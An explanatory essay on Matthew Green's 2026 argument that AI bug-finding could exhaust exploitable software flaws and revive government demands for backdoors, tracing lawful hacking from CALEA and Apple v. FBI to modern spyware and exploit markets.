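# Matthew Green's argument that AI could make software too secure for government hacking

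## What did Matthew Green argue?

Encryption often prevents police and intelligence agencies from reading a suspect's messages as they travel between phones. Many agencies therefore break into the phone itself by exploiting mistakes in its software. In August 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI would soon help companies find and fix so many of these mistakes that the agencies would no longer be able to break in. He expected governments to respond by pressing the companies to build a way in on purpose.

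In *Everything is about to “go dark”*, a blog post published on 14 August 2026, Green worried that AI would make software "much too secure". He has designed and analysed cryptographic systems for wireless networks and payments, and he researches how cryptography can protect people's privacy. This is an odd worry for someone with that background, and he called it "a perverse thing" himself. He welcomes the better software but fears the political reaction to it.

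### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to gain access. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but only on devices that install it.

A case from October 2026 had all of these. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several parties using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. An attacker who exploited it could take control of the computer behind any website that still ran the faulty version. The plan was to get the patch onto servers before anyone announced the flaw, since attackers would also learn from an announcement where to look. The fix came out more than six hours early, and from then on a website's safety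 depended on how quickly its owner installed it.

Until its finders reported it, the PHP flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Zero-days are valuable to government hackers because no patch exists to block them. But hackers can lose one at any time through rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. Dan Lorenc, whose team shipped the early PHP fix, had heard from one of the original researchers that something was coming, and his team found the flaw that night. Because they had a hint, their discovery was not fully independent, but it shows how quickly others can find a vulnerability once they know roughly where to look. U.S. officials use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for government use.

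One exploit can be enough to break into a web server, but a modern phone has several layers of defence. An exploit usually gets past only one layer, so an intruder needs an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence. In lawful hacking, a government agency breaks into a device with legal authority, usually a warrant.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company carrying it has no readable copy to give the police. Exceptional access, or a backdoor, is a way in that a maker builds on purpose so that authorities can read otherwise protected data. A company cannot remove a backdoor that the law requires, whereas it can patch a vulnerability as soon as it learns of it. "Going dark" is the FBI's phrase for losing the ability to read data that it has legal authority to obtain, and Green borrowed it for his title.

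### The argument in seven steps

Green wrote his argument as a story that runs from the wiretaps of the early 2000s to the near future. Put in order, it has seven steps, and they are claims of different kinds:

1. Encryption closed off older kinds of surveillance (fact).
2. Agencies turned to hacking, and the demand for backdoors lost its urgency (fact, with an interpretation of the cause).
3. AI models now find flaws at scale, and companies are fixing them (fact).
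4. Major programs are "likely to run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" within two years (forecast).
5. Police and intelligence agencies lose access to a large class of devices and programs (forecast).
6. Governments demand backdoors again and press companies hard to build them (politics).
7. Those backdoors mostly weaken the countries that demand them (politics, resting on a technical forecast).

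Green illustrates older surveillance with *The Wire*, a television series that began in 2002, in which Baltimore police tap drug dealers' payphones and disposable mobiles using methods that an officer from 1989 would have recognised. Smartphones at first gave investigators access to more data, because they stored it as well as transmitting it. Then, in about 2010, Apple began to encrypt the iPhone's storage with a key derived from the owner's passcode, and a year later it added end-to-end encryption to iPhone text messages. WhatsApp had 600 million users by 2014 and nearly a billion by 2016, when all of them had end-to-end encryption switched on by default. By then, FBI director James Comey had begun the bureau's "Going Dark" campaign, calling for a national conversation about what technology companies could do, or what the law could compel them to do, to make such data readable again.

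This argument assumes that the encryption itself holds, and events since August have made that assumption less safe. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Green had also been writing on X about AI and codebreaking. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), the veteran security writer Bruce Schneier described those posts as rather pessimistic about how far AI might outdo humans at breaking both symmetric ciphers, in which the two sides share one secret key, and public-key ciphers, in which they do not. Schneier was more hopeful because he trusts the wide safety margins that cryptographers tend to build in.

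Those posts belong to a separate argument, about breaking encryption itself rather than using software flaws to get around it. If AI broke the ciphers that protect ordinary messages, agencies could go back to reading intercepted traffic, and the first step of the August argument would no longer hold. It would still hold if companies replaced the weak systems in time.

In the second step of his argument, Green recounts how the FBI sought Apple's help in 2016 with a shooter's locked iPhone. He writes that the bureau "ordered" Apple to help, but *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) records that a federal magistrate did so at the FBI's request. The dispute ended when an outside company offered to hack the phone. Agencies then bought tools such as GrayKey, which unlocks phones, and Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells for hacking them remotely. They kept asking for backdoors,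 but Green writes that "the urgency was gone".

Green gives some of the credit for the decline in demand for backdoors to the academics and engineers who warned that hostile states could abuse them, but he suspects that the supply of hacking tools mattered more. If he is right, demand for backdoors should rise as the supply of exploits falls. If the experts' warnings persuaded officials, demand might stay low, because the warnings would still be sound after the hacking tools were lost. Green offers no evidence to show which explanation is correct.

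Green's argument about AI starts with Mythos, the Anthropic model that became known in April 2026 for its skill at finding software flaws. He adds that OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories Z.ai and Moonshot soon showed that no single company would have a monopoly on this skill. Attackers can use the same models, but Green still expects defenders to come out ahead, for two reasons. Companies are working through a backlog of flaws, some of them decades old, and each one they fix is permanently gone from the current version. They are also rebuilding their automated testing systems so that an AI model scans each change to the code before a person handles it. His forecast depends on both removing old flaws and slowing the arrival of new ones.

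*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an earlier essay on Schneier's website, also predicts that defenders with AI will end up with the advantage over attackers with AI, but because models will get better at writing secure software in the first place. The evidence from the spring is stronger for AI finding flaws than for the flaws getting fixed. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of ProPublica, in an article that Techdirt republished in August, reported that Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in a single Microsoft product, SharePoint, in April alone, and was finding them faster than Microsoft could patch them. Until a company fixes a flaw it knows about, anyone else who finds the flaw can still exploit it.

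Green forecasts that the industry will soon hit "some sort of a ceiling on the number of useful bugs", which he says "does feel likely". He does not estimate how many flaws remain in any product or how fast the number is falling. He doubts anyone could, because he suspects that even counting the bugs in a piece of code is uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it reliably for every case. His two-year forecast is therefore an expert's judgement of the pace of events. Counted from the post, it runs to August 2028.

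The fifth step follows from the fourth only if scarcity is enough to make an agency lose access, and there is good reason to think it might be. If getting into a phone takes a chain of exploits, a patch that removes one link disables the whole chain until someone finds a replacement. As replacements become harder to find, the agency spends more time without a working chain, even though the phone still has many flaws.

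Green predicts that companies will then face enormous political pressure to redesign their products for exceptional access. A redesign would be necessary because a company that runs an end-to-end encrypted service has no key to hand over. He says the debate over exceptional access never really ended, but mostly went into hibernation in the United States and turned into something worse in Britain. Officials might also act before the exploits ran out if they believed they were about to lose them, so this step doesn't depend on the forecast coming fully true.

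Green adds that some governments would ask for backdoors in the hope of spying on other governments. Before AI, the targets might never have noticed. He expects this tactic to work less well now, presumably because a foreign government can use its own models to search the software it buys. That government might even stop using American software. The backdoor would then remain mainly in the devices of the country that ordered it, just as that country was finally getting its own systems secure. Its adversaries could then look for ways to use the backdoor against it.

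Green reworded this last point after publication. He first wrote about the United States weakening its own systems, but later wrote that the new backdoors would "probably only affect the countries that demand them", so the warning now applies to any government.

### How far the claim reaches

Green's claim in the post is much narrower than its title, which says that "everything" will go dark. He does not expect AI to find every bug, and he expects agencies to lose access only to "advanced (well-maintained) devices and pieces of software". That description covers a current iPhone whose owner installs each update, but not a cheap handset that no longer receives patches or a good phone whose owner puts off updating it. Police could still get into many of the unpatched phones. They would lose access to people who keep good equipment up to date, and that group probably includes many of the most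 careful targets.

Green's two-year forecast covers only remotely exploitable flaws, which an intruder can use over a network without touching the device. Pegasus depends on flaws of this kind. Police who have seized a phone can instead attack it through its cable port or its hardware, and Green names GrayKey, a tool for doing this, among those that agencies have relied on. If the forecast came true exactly as stated, intelligence services that hack from a distance would suffer far more than police laboratories that unlock seized phones. The conclusion that law enforcement as a whole is about to go dark depends on the further assumption that the flaws used on seized phones will also become scarce, which Green does not argue for separately.

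Green asks what to do and answers "I honestly have no idea". He says the post is not a call to action, and he does not suggest that companies should fix fewer flaws or that governments should slow the AI models that find them. He hopes only that people will make the right choices this time because those choices are right.

### From a thread to the press

Green first set out the idea in a thread on X in early August 2026 and expanded it in the post of 14 August, according to *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), an article from the French technology site Begeek. The news site TechCrunch covered the argument on 31 August. Begeek's article followed on 1 September and included the views of people who find and sell exploits for a living, who disagree about whether valuable exploits will become scarce.

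On 7 September, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described Green's argument in terms of a market. Companies and researchers hunt for flaws because governments pay for exploits, and the trade can last only while there are flaws left to find. Agencies that buy commercial hacking tools would in effect be competing with the AI systems that software makers use to remove the flaws. Ofonagoro wrote that the supply "could shrink", which is a milder prediction than Green's and easier to defend. A smaller supply might only raise prices, which a rich government can pay. Green's political conclusion holds only if the shortage is so severe that even rich governments can't buy the exploits they need.

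Begeek credited Green with the view that the past decade had been "une trêve bancale", a shaky truce, in which governments did not impose backdoors everywhere and in exchange had a hacking market that they paid for. Green's post does not use the word "truce" and instead makes a comparison with "a market that was just pricing supply". A truce requires two sides to agree, but in Green's account there was no agreement, and the agencies stopped insisting on backdoors because they could buy what they needed.

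## How did hacking come to take the place of backdoors?

For most of the twentieth century, American police could listen to a suspect's calls without breaking into anything. In *Going Dark*, the speech that opened the FBI's public campaign, Comey (2014) recalled that agents simply identified the suspect's phone, obtained a court order and tapped the line through the single company that carried the calls. This worked because a telephone company could hear everything on its own lines.

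By the early 1990s, mobile phones and digital switching had made calls harder to wiretap. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered interception. It now covers broadband providers too. CALEA is a kind of exceptional access, and it has been US law for three decades. It required a smaller change from carriers than a backdoor would require from an encrypted messaging service, because carriers could already listen to the calls they handled.

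Even so, the interception equipment gave intruders a target. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reported that foreign states and others had exploited weaknesses related to these requirements in a "small but troubling number of cases". Green is one of the paper's fifteen authors.

In 1993 the US government also proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government master key. It would give its owner strong protection against everyone except the authorities. Other governments then proposed key escrow, in which trusted companies would hold copies of people's encryption keys and hand them over when they received a warrant.

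*Keys Under Doormats* followed a 1997 study of these plans by many of the same researchers. That study found that police could have quick access only if someone kept extremely sensitive keys within reach at all times, where a dishonest employee could leak them or an attacker could steal them. Every publicly proposed design also had major flaws. Governments gave up on key escrow in 2000. *Keys Under Doormats* attributes this to industry pressure during the dotcom boom and political resistance from the European Union, among other causes, but also says that the 1997 findings had "helped policymakers decide".

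In 1992 the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that, without new powers, agents would within three years be able to understand no more than 40% of what they intercepted on wiretaps, and in the worst case none of it. That did not happen. By 2015, according to Abelson and colleagues, agencies had far better surveillance than in 1992, because they had found other ways to reach much larger quantities of data. Green's forecast resembles the FBI's failed one in that he also predicts agencies will lose a means of surveillance. But he opposes the new powers he expects to follow, whereas the FBI was asking for new powers when it made its prediction.

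### Encryption by default

Apple had already been encrypting iPhones and their messages for several years when, in 2014, its new operating system began to encrypt the data stored on many iPhones by default, in a way that kept Apple from unlocking them. This change alarmed Comey, and Google soon announced that it would do the same for Android. Police with a locked phone could previously hope for help from its maker, but now a court order to the maker might produce nothing.

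Messages also became encrypted by default over the next eighteen months. WhatsApp began encrypting ordinary chats in 2014 and had extended the protection to photos, videos and calls by April 2016, as MacRumors (2016) reported. Because users didn't have to turn it on, it protected even careless criminals.

Comey gave his speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 16 October 2014. He distinguished "data in motion", such as calls and live chats, from "data at rest", such as the photos and old messages on a phone, and complained that the FBI was losing access to both. CALEA did not cover most of the thousands of companies that by then offered some way to communicate. He wanted "a regulatory or legislative fix" that would hold all of them to the same standard.

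Comey also considered the ways around encryption that his critics had suggested. Police could still get metadata, the records of who called whom and from where, but it does not show what anyone said. They could ask Apple for iPhone backups stored online, but the people with the most to hide would be the least likely to make them. Guessing the passcode could fail because some phones erase the encryption key after too many wrong attempts. A judge might jail a suspect for refusing to reveal the passcode, but Comey thought a child abuser would happily serve 30 days for contempt to avoid 30 years for the crime.

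Hacking a phone through a mistake in its software was not on his list. He came closest when he said that companies should design interception in from the start, rather than rely on "a patchwork solution when law enforcement comes knocking after the fact". He also refused to call what he wanted a backdoor and called it a "front door" instead, meaning that courts and published law would govern its use. This addresses a worry about secret surveillance but doesn't solve the engineering problem, because an intruder who finds the same way in can use it illegally.

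Comey had little evidence of harm at that point. He described murders and other crimes, but police had solved each of them with data they were able to get from phones. When he took questions afterwards, PBS reported, he could not name a rescue that had depended on such access. "Logic tells me there are going to be cases like that," he said.

### The experts' alternative, and their objections

Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau, who study computer security and surveillance, had already proposed an alternative. The FBI's wish to extend the CALEA approach to internet services worried them. *Going Bright* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2013) suggested that exploiting "naturally occurring bugs" in suspects' devices might be better. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) developed the idea at length, proposing that police with a wiretap order should use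 existing flaws to get into those devices.

They argued that hacking would do less harm than backdoors. A law that requires interception features adds a new weakness to every customer's product, including those of the great majority who will never be named in a court order. The flaws that police would exploit already exist, and each hack reaches only the device that the agents attack. The researchers knew that hacking had risks too. An agency that relies on a flaw has a reason to keep it secret, which leaves everyone else exposed, and criminals might get hold of the agency's tools. The researchers therefore wanted police to report the flaws they found or bought to the software's maker, so that it could fix them.

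That recommendation would defeat itself if flaws were scarce, because each report would bring the agency closer to having none left to use. Bellovin and colleagues did not expect flaws to run out. They assumed that almost every operating system and application contains flaws an intruder could use, that programmers would keep making mistakes in software this complex, and that a reported flaw would stay useful for some time while the maker wrote a patch and users installed it. This was a reasonable assumption in 2014, when finding flaws took scarce and expensive human skill and decades of effort had not removed all the flaws from any major program.

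Green's forecast contradicts this expectation, at least for well-maintained products. It also changes the choice that Bellovin and colleagues gave officials, which was between mandated access and access through existing flaws. Both options let the police in. If the flaws ran out, refusing mandated access would mean that the police could not get into those products at all, which is much harder to ask of a government.

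*Keys Under Doormats* appeared in July 2015, nine months after Comey's speech. Its authors included Bellovin, Blaze and Landau, along with several of the best-known figures in cryptography. The paper responded to both Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, who had said that Britain must not allow a means of communication that the authorities could not read even with a warrant.

Part of their objection was that exceptional access would undo good engineering. Many services had begun to delete each encryption key immediately after use, a practice called forward secrecy, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. A service cannot do this if it must be able to decrypt old messages for the police. The keys kept for the police would also be a target for hostile intelligence services. Security engineers normally protect such valuable keys by storing them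 offline or splitting them among several people, but the police wanted access too quickly for either precaution to be practical. As an example of the risk, Abelson and colleagues cited Google, where Chinese agents had broken into the database that listed surveillance targets.

The other technical objection was that backdoors would make software more complex. Each new feature in a program can interact with the rest in unforeseen ways, and hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to add and test a backdoor. Police would mostly use it in secret, which would make testing even harder.

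"Keys Under Doormats" argued that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If Britain could compel an American company to provide access, China could demand the same of a British one, and somebody would have to decide which governments deserved it. The paper asked officials for a concrete technical proposal that outsiders could examine, and complained that the closest they had come to a specification was Comey's "front door".

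### Apple v. FBI

On 2 December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone 5C that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for his job with the county. As the U.S. Attorney's Office (2016) told the court, the FBI had a search warrant, and the county, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. But the FBI did not know the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed growing delays between guesses.

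On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). She did not tell Apple to decrypt anything. She told it to help the FBI guess, by doing three things:

- disabling the automatic erasure;
- letting the FBI enter passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection;
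- removing any delay between guesses that the software added.

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, so with those protections gone a computer could try them all. The order suggested that Apple supply a software file bearing its digital signature. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not make the file itself. The file would include the phone's unique identifier so that it worked on no other device, and it would run in temporary memory without altering the data. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send guesses remotely.

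Apple refused the same day. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote that Apple had given the FBI the data it held and made its engineers available, but that the government now wanted "something we consider too dangerous to create". He compared the software to a master key and argued that, once it existed, people could use the technique "over and over again, on any number of devices".

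As a claim about theft, this was open to challenge, because someone who stole the finished file would have had to change the identifier to use it on a second phone, and the changed file would have needed a new signature from Apple. Cook's legal argument was stronger. The order rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that gives federal courts a general power to issue the orders they need. If one judge could use the Act to make Apple write this software for one phone, another judge could use it for the next. Cook feared that a later court might order software to intercept messages or switch on a phone's microphone. Comey had asked Congress for a new law in October 2014, and sixteen months later the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act.

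The case left no ruling on whether the government can force a company to weaken its own product. On 21 March prosecutors reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone, and a week later that it had worked. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled Pym's order on 29 March and dismissed both sides' motions as moot.

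For five years most people believed that the outside party was Cellebrite, an Israeli company. Schneier (2021), in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone*, passed on a Washington Post investigation that instead named an Australian firm, Azimuth Security. Motherboard's own source supported that account. Mark Dowd of Azimuth had found a flaw in open-source Mozilla code that Apple used to let accessories connect through the phone's charging port. His colleague David Wang wrote an exploit for it and combined it with others in a chain he named Condor. The chain that Azimuth sold the FBI did roughly what the court had ordered Apple to build software to do. It got past the automatic erasure and let the FBI try all 10,000 codes, as the Australian magazine Information Age explained.

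The FBI paid $900,000 for the method, according to BGR's *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone*. About a month after the FBI unlocked the phone, Mozilla fixed one of the flaws in the chain without knowing that anyone had used it, which shows how easily an agency can lose a tool of this kind. The government was unlikely to have told Apple how the method worked, because Azimuth kept sole legal ownership of it. Officials told Reuters that this made disclosure through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process highly unlikely, according to Fortune's *We May Never Know Exactly How the FBI Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* (2016). So the first famous success of lawful hacking did not follow the rule Bellovin and colleagues had proposed, under which police would report the flaws they used.

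The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed by poor FBI communication* (2018) reported that the phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot.

### What the inspector general found

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official who had testified to Congress about the case, later began to worry that her staff had misled her. She suspected that someone in the bureau had been able to open the phone all along and had kept quiet. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated and concluded in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) that the FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified and prosecutors went to court, so neither had given false information. It also concluded that the FBI had not looked properly for a way in.

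Two units in the same division could have worked on the problem. The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which mostly handled criminal cases, led the search. The Remote Operations Unit did hacking, largely for national security, and its chief said nobody had asked him for help. He believed a "line in the sand" kept his classified techniques out of criminal cases. On 11 February 2016, he heard a general appeal for any kind of solution at a managers' meeting and began calling his outside suppliers. One had already done almost 90 percent of the work on a method for that model of phone but had set it aside for other projects. It finished the work at his request and came forward on 16 March.

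The FBI disputed part of this, telling the investigators that the supplier had developed the technique on its own and had approached the bureau unprompted. DOJ OIG gave more weight to the Remote Operations chief, who managed the relationship with the supplier and whose account matched those of two colleagues. One of them, the head of the cryptographic unit, had no reason to favor him. When the hack worked, the cryptographic chief was angry that the case against Apple could not go forward, and he asked why the Remote Operations chief had brought in a supplier at all. Hess told investigators that the phone had been the "poster child" for the Going Dark problem, and she feared that the cryptographic chief had wanted a court victory more than a way into the phone.

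The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took the findings as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI had cared more about setting a legal precedent than about this particular phone. That fits the behaviour of the cryptographic unit's chief, but it fits the bureau as a whole less well, since another part of the same division found the supplier that made the precedent impossible, and the investigators found no one who had hidden a working method.

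### Why did the pressure ease?

After 2016 American agencies mostly paid for ways into phones, and the campaign for a new law weakened. The experts' arguments against such a law may help explain why. If they changed minds, it was more likely in Congress than at the FBI, which went to court against Apple seven months after *Keys Under Doormats* came out. Nobody in government produced the detailed proposal that *Keys Under Doormats* had asked for. Officials had also dropped key escrow in 2000, after the 1997 study, though the experts themselves, in their history of the 1990s, give much of the credit for that to companies and European governments.

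Green prefers the other explanation, that agencies pushed less for backdoors because they could buy exploits instead. His judgement is more credible than an FBI official's would be, because he helped write *Keys Under Doormats* and is playing down his own side's influence. The timing also supports him, since the 2016 dispute ended with the purchase of an exploit, which cost little compared with a long fight against one of the world's richest companies.

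The inspector general's findings only partly fit the market explanation. On that explanation, the FBI should have stopped seeking Apple's help once it had bought a working tool, yet the chief of its cryptographic unit still wanted the case against Apple. Azimuth's hack removed his legal argument, because prosecutors had told the court that they needed Apple's help and the hack showed that they did not. DOJ OIG pointed out that the government had to withdraw that claim in this case "and by implication in other cases".

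Exploits may therefore have held back the demand for backdoors by giving agencies another route to the data and by making it hard to argue in court that no other route existed. If exploits became scarce, officials who had always wanted a mandate could make that argument again. The objections in *Keys Under Doormats* would still apply, because none of them depends on how many flaws are left in the software.

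## How do governments hack phones and computers?

Governments hack both phones in their possession and phones their owners are still carrying. The FBI had the San Bernardino iPhone in hand when it broke into it in 2016, and police laboratories routinely do this kind of hacking with tools they buy. Hacking a phone that its owner is still carrying requires spyware, which far fewer organisations know how to make.

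### Unlocking a seized phone

The best-known tools for hacking seized phones are GrayKey and the products of Cellebrite, the company people wrongly credited with the San Bernardino hack. An examiner connects the phone to the tool, which exploits flaws in the phone to copy its data or remove the limits on guessing the passcode. Other software then sorts the copied data into messages, photos and locations. The examiner doesn't need to know which flaws the tool exploits, and the tool's maker keeps them secret so that Apple and Google can't fix them.

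The tool can reach much more data if someone has unlocked the phone since it was last switched on. Until the owner first enters the passcode, most of an iPhone's data stays encrypted. Afterwards the phone keeps many of the decryption keys in memory, even with the screen locked, because apps need them in the background. Examiners call this state "after first unlock". Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted themselves after about three days without an unlock, so the police have limited time before a seized phone becomes harder to search.

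Apple has also restricted what a device plugged into the charging port can do, and Cellebrite may have found a way around those restrictions. Schneier (2026), in *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day*, passed on a blogger's report about a leaked Cellebrite document. The document describes Advanced Unlocks, a product that works on phones in the after-first-unlock state even when their owners have turned on Apple's extra port restrictions. The product uses a dedicated appliance with a range of about eight metres, which suggests it reaches the phone by radio. If so, it depends on a flaw that an intruder can exploit without touching the phone, and Green's two-year forecast might then cover some police unlocking tools as well as spyware.

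### Infecting a phone from a distance

Spyware runs while the owner keeps using the phone, so it can keep sending police new material, whereas seizing a phone gives them only what was on it that day. Spyware reads messages after the phone has decrypted them, so end-to-end encryption doesn't protect them. It can also switch on the microphone and camera.

The most powerful spyware can get into a phone without its user clicking on anything. Graphite, made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions, can do this, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), an NPR report. The FBI ran a pilot of Pegasus, Graphite's better-known rival, from late 2020 to mid-2021, and the New York Times reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite.

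Other spyware depends on tricking people into installing it. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) describes a program that posed as a support app and targeted Italian iPhone users for six months before Apple removed it. Tricking the target lets the attacker skip at least the first step of breaking in, so this method could still work if exploits became scarce.

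The FBI also builds its own tools. In 2015 it took over Playpen, a child-abuse website whose visitors hid their locations with the anonymity network Tor, and kept it running for about two weeks. Agents used the site to send visitors' computers a small program that reported their real internet addresses. The program collected much less data than Pegasus does, but it reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries under a single warrant.

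### Why one patch can disable a tool

Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones, shows how attackers chain exploits together to take over a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits that combine into five full chains. An attack began when the phone's browser loaded a malicious web page. One exploit let the page run the attacker's code inside the browser, and another defeated a check that iPhones use to stop intruders from hijacking a program. The code then had to escape the sandbox, which isolates the browser from the rest of the phone. Further exploits gave it control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and got past a last layer of protection around the kernel's memory.

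The kit contained so many exploits because Apple kept fixing the flaws. Five of the 23 did only the first job, breaking in through the browser, and each covered a different range of iOS versions released between 2019 and 2023. Apple fixed the last of those browser flaws in January 2024 with iOS 17.3. One of Coruna's exploits for the final layer still worked on iOS 17.4, but it could not be used there because the kit no longer had a working browser exploit.

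A company that sells access to phones therefore has to keep replacing the tools that Apple and Google break. In a leaked document, Cellebrite promises a method that is "more resilient to Apple's OS changes", which suggests that updates regularly disable its tools.

### Who makes and sells the exploits

Very few police forces could build a chain like Coruna's. Usually, a researcher first finds a flaw and writes an exploit for it. The researcher can report the flaw to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell the exploit to a broker such as Crowdfense, which is based in the United Arab Emirates and resells to governments and their suppliers. Spyware companies buy exploits and also employ their own researchers. They link the exploits into a chain, add the program that collects the data, and sell the finished product to agencies.

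Police mostly buy at that last stage. Intelligence agencies have their own researchers and also buy individual exploits from specialist contractors, so the difference is one of degree. People and companies also move between police and intelligence work. Azimuth Security, which sold the FBI a way into the San Bernardino phone, later became part of Trenchant, the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, traces the career of Williams, a Trenchant manager who worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007, then joined Linchpin Labs, a small firm that L3Harris bought along with Azimuth.

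Intelligence agencies have a reason not to lend their best hacking tools to the police, because a defendant can ask the court how investigators obtained the evidence, and the answer may reveal the software flaw that the tool exploits. In 2017 prosecutors dropped one of the Playpen cases rather than show the defence the exploit the FBI had used. If exploits became scarce, police might therefore lose the ability to hack phones and computers while an intelligence agency in the same country kept it.

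### What the law requires

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, generally requires a warrant for both kinds of hacking. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* that police normally need a warrant even to search a phone they take from someone they have arrested.

Remote hacking also raised the question of which judge could sign the warrant. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally limited magistrate judges to authorizing searches in their own districts. Playpen's visitors had hidden their locations, so the FBI didn't know which districts they were in. A magistrate judge in Virginia signed the FBI's warrant anyway. Several courts later ruled that she had exceeded her authority, though most still admitted the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

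A change to Rule 41 took effect on 1 December 2016. A judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can now authorise a remote search of computers elsewhere in two situations:

- someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or its data is;
- agents are investigating the hacking of computers in five or more districts.

The change determined where agents can apply for a warrant. It did not lower the standard of evidence they must meet, and it set no rules about which flaws they may exploit or whether they must report those flaws afterwards.

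Agents who want to intercept live conversations must also satisfy the federal wiretap law, known as Title III, which requires them to explain why ordinary methods have failed or would be unlikely to work. Gary Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, told Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in a July letter that it had to meet this standard before using Graphite. A 2023 executive order by President Biden also bars agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments.

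German law distinguishes between two kinds of hacking by how much data the police can collect. In "source interception", they infect a device to record only communications that they could also have intercepted, in encrypted form, on the network. According to the German parliament's research service, source interception must also always meet the conditions for an ordinary wiretap. In an "online search", police can go through everything stored on the device.

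In June 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down source interception for crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or less. A later Bundestag paper summarized the result as allowing police spyware only for especially serious crimes. The court also found a formal defect in the law on online searches, because parliament had not named the constitutional right that the law restricts, but it kept the law in force until parliament replaces it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025).

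### How often governments do it

American courts publish detailed figures on wiretaps but not on hacking. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records 1,735 authorised wiretaps, of which 525 ran into encryption. Officials could not read the messages in 486 of those 525, more than nine in ten. The total excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance.

Investigators now encounter encryption far more often than when the FBI began its campaign. In 2015, state investigators encountered it in only seven wiretaps. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) used that number to dismiss the warnings of the time. In 2025, state investigators encountered encryption in 229 wiretaps, even though the total number of state and federal wiretaps had fallen by 58% over the decade.

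These figures complicate Green's account, in which hacking tools made the demand for backdoors less urgent. If police regularly hacked phones to get around encryption on wiretaps, they should have been able to read the messages in more than a tenth of the encrypted wiretaps. Most wiretaps are for drug investigations, and spyware is probably too expensive or too closely guarded to use in nearly all of them. Police may still have got many of the messages later by seizing and unlocking phones, which the wiretap statistics would not show.

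Nobody publishes a national count of phones American police have unlocked, but the number is clearly far larger than the number of wiretaps. The research group Upturn sent public-records requests to police departments and reported in 2020 that more than 2,000 state and local agencies had bought extraction tools. It estimated that such agencies had carried out hundreds of thousands of extractions since 2015, often without a warrant. Many of those phones would have been already unlocked or weakly protected, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often police needed an exploit.

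In Britain, the judges who oversee surveillance approved 3,028 warrants for "targeted equipment interference" in 2024 and refused eight, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*. Equipment interference is the British legal term for hacking, but it also covers simpler acts, such as secretly copying a phone during a search. The judges approved about as many warrants for targeted interception (3,058), as well as 29 bulk warrants, which are not limited to named targets. The 3,028 warrants include those for both police and intelligence agencies, so the figure can't show how many people the police infected with spyware.

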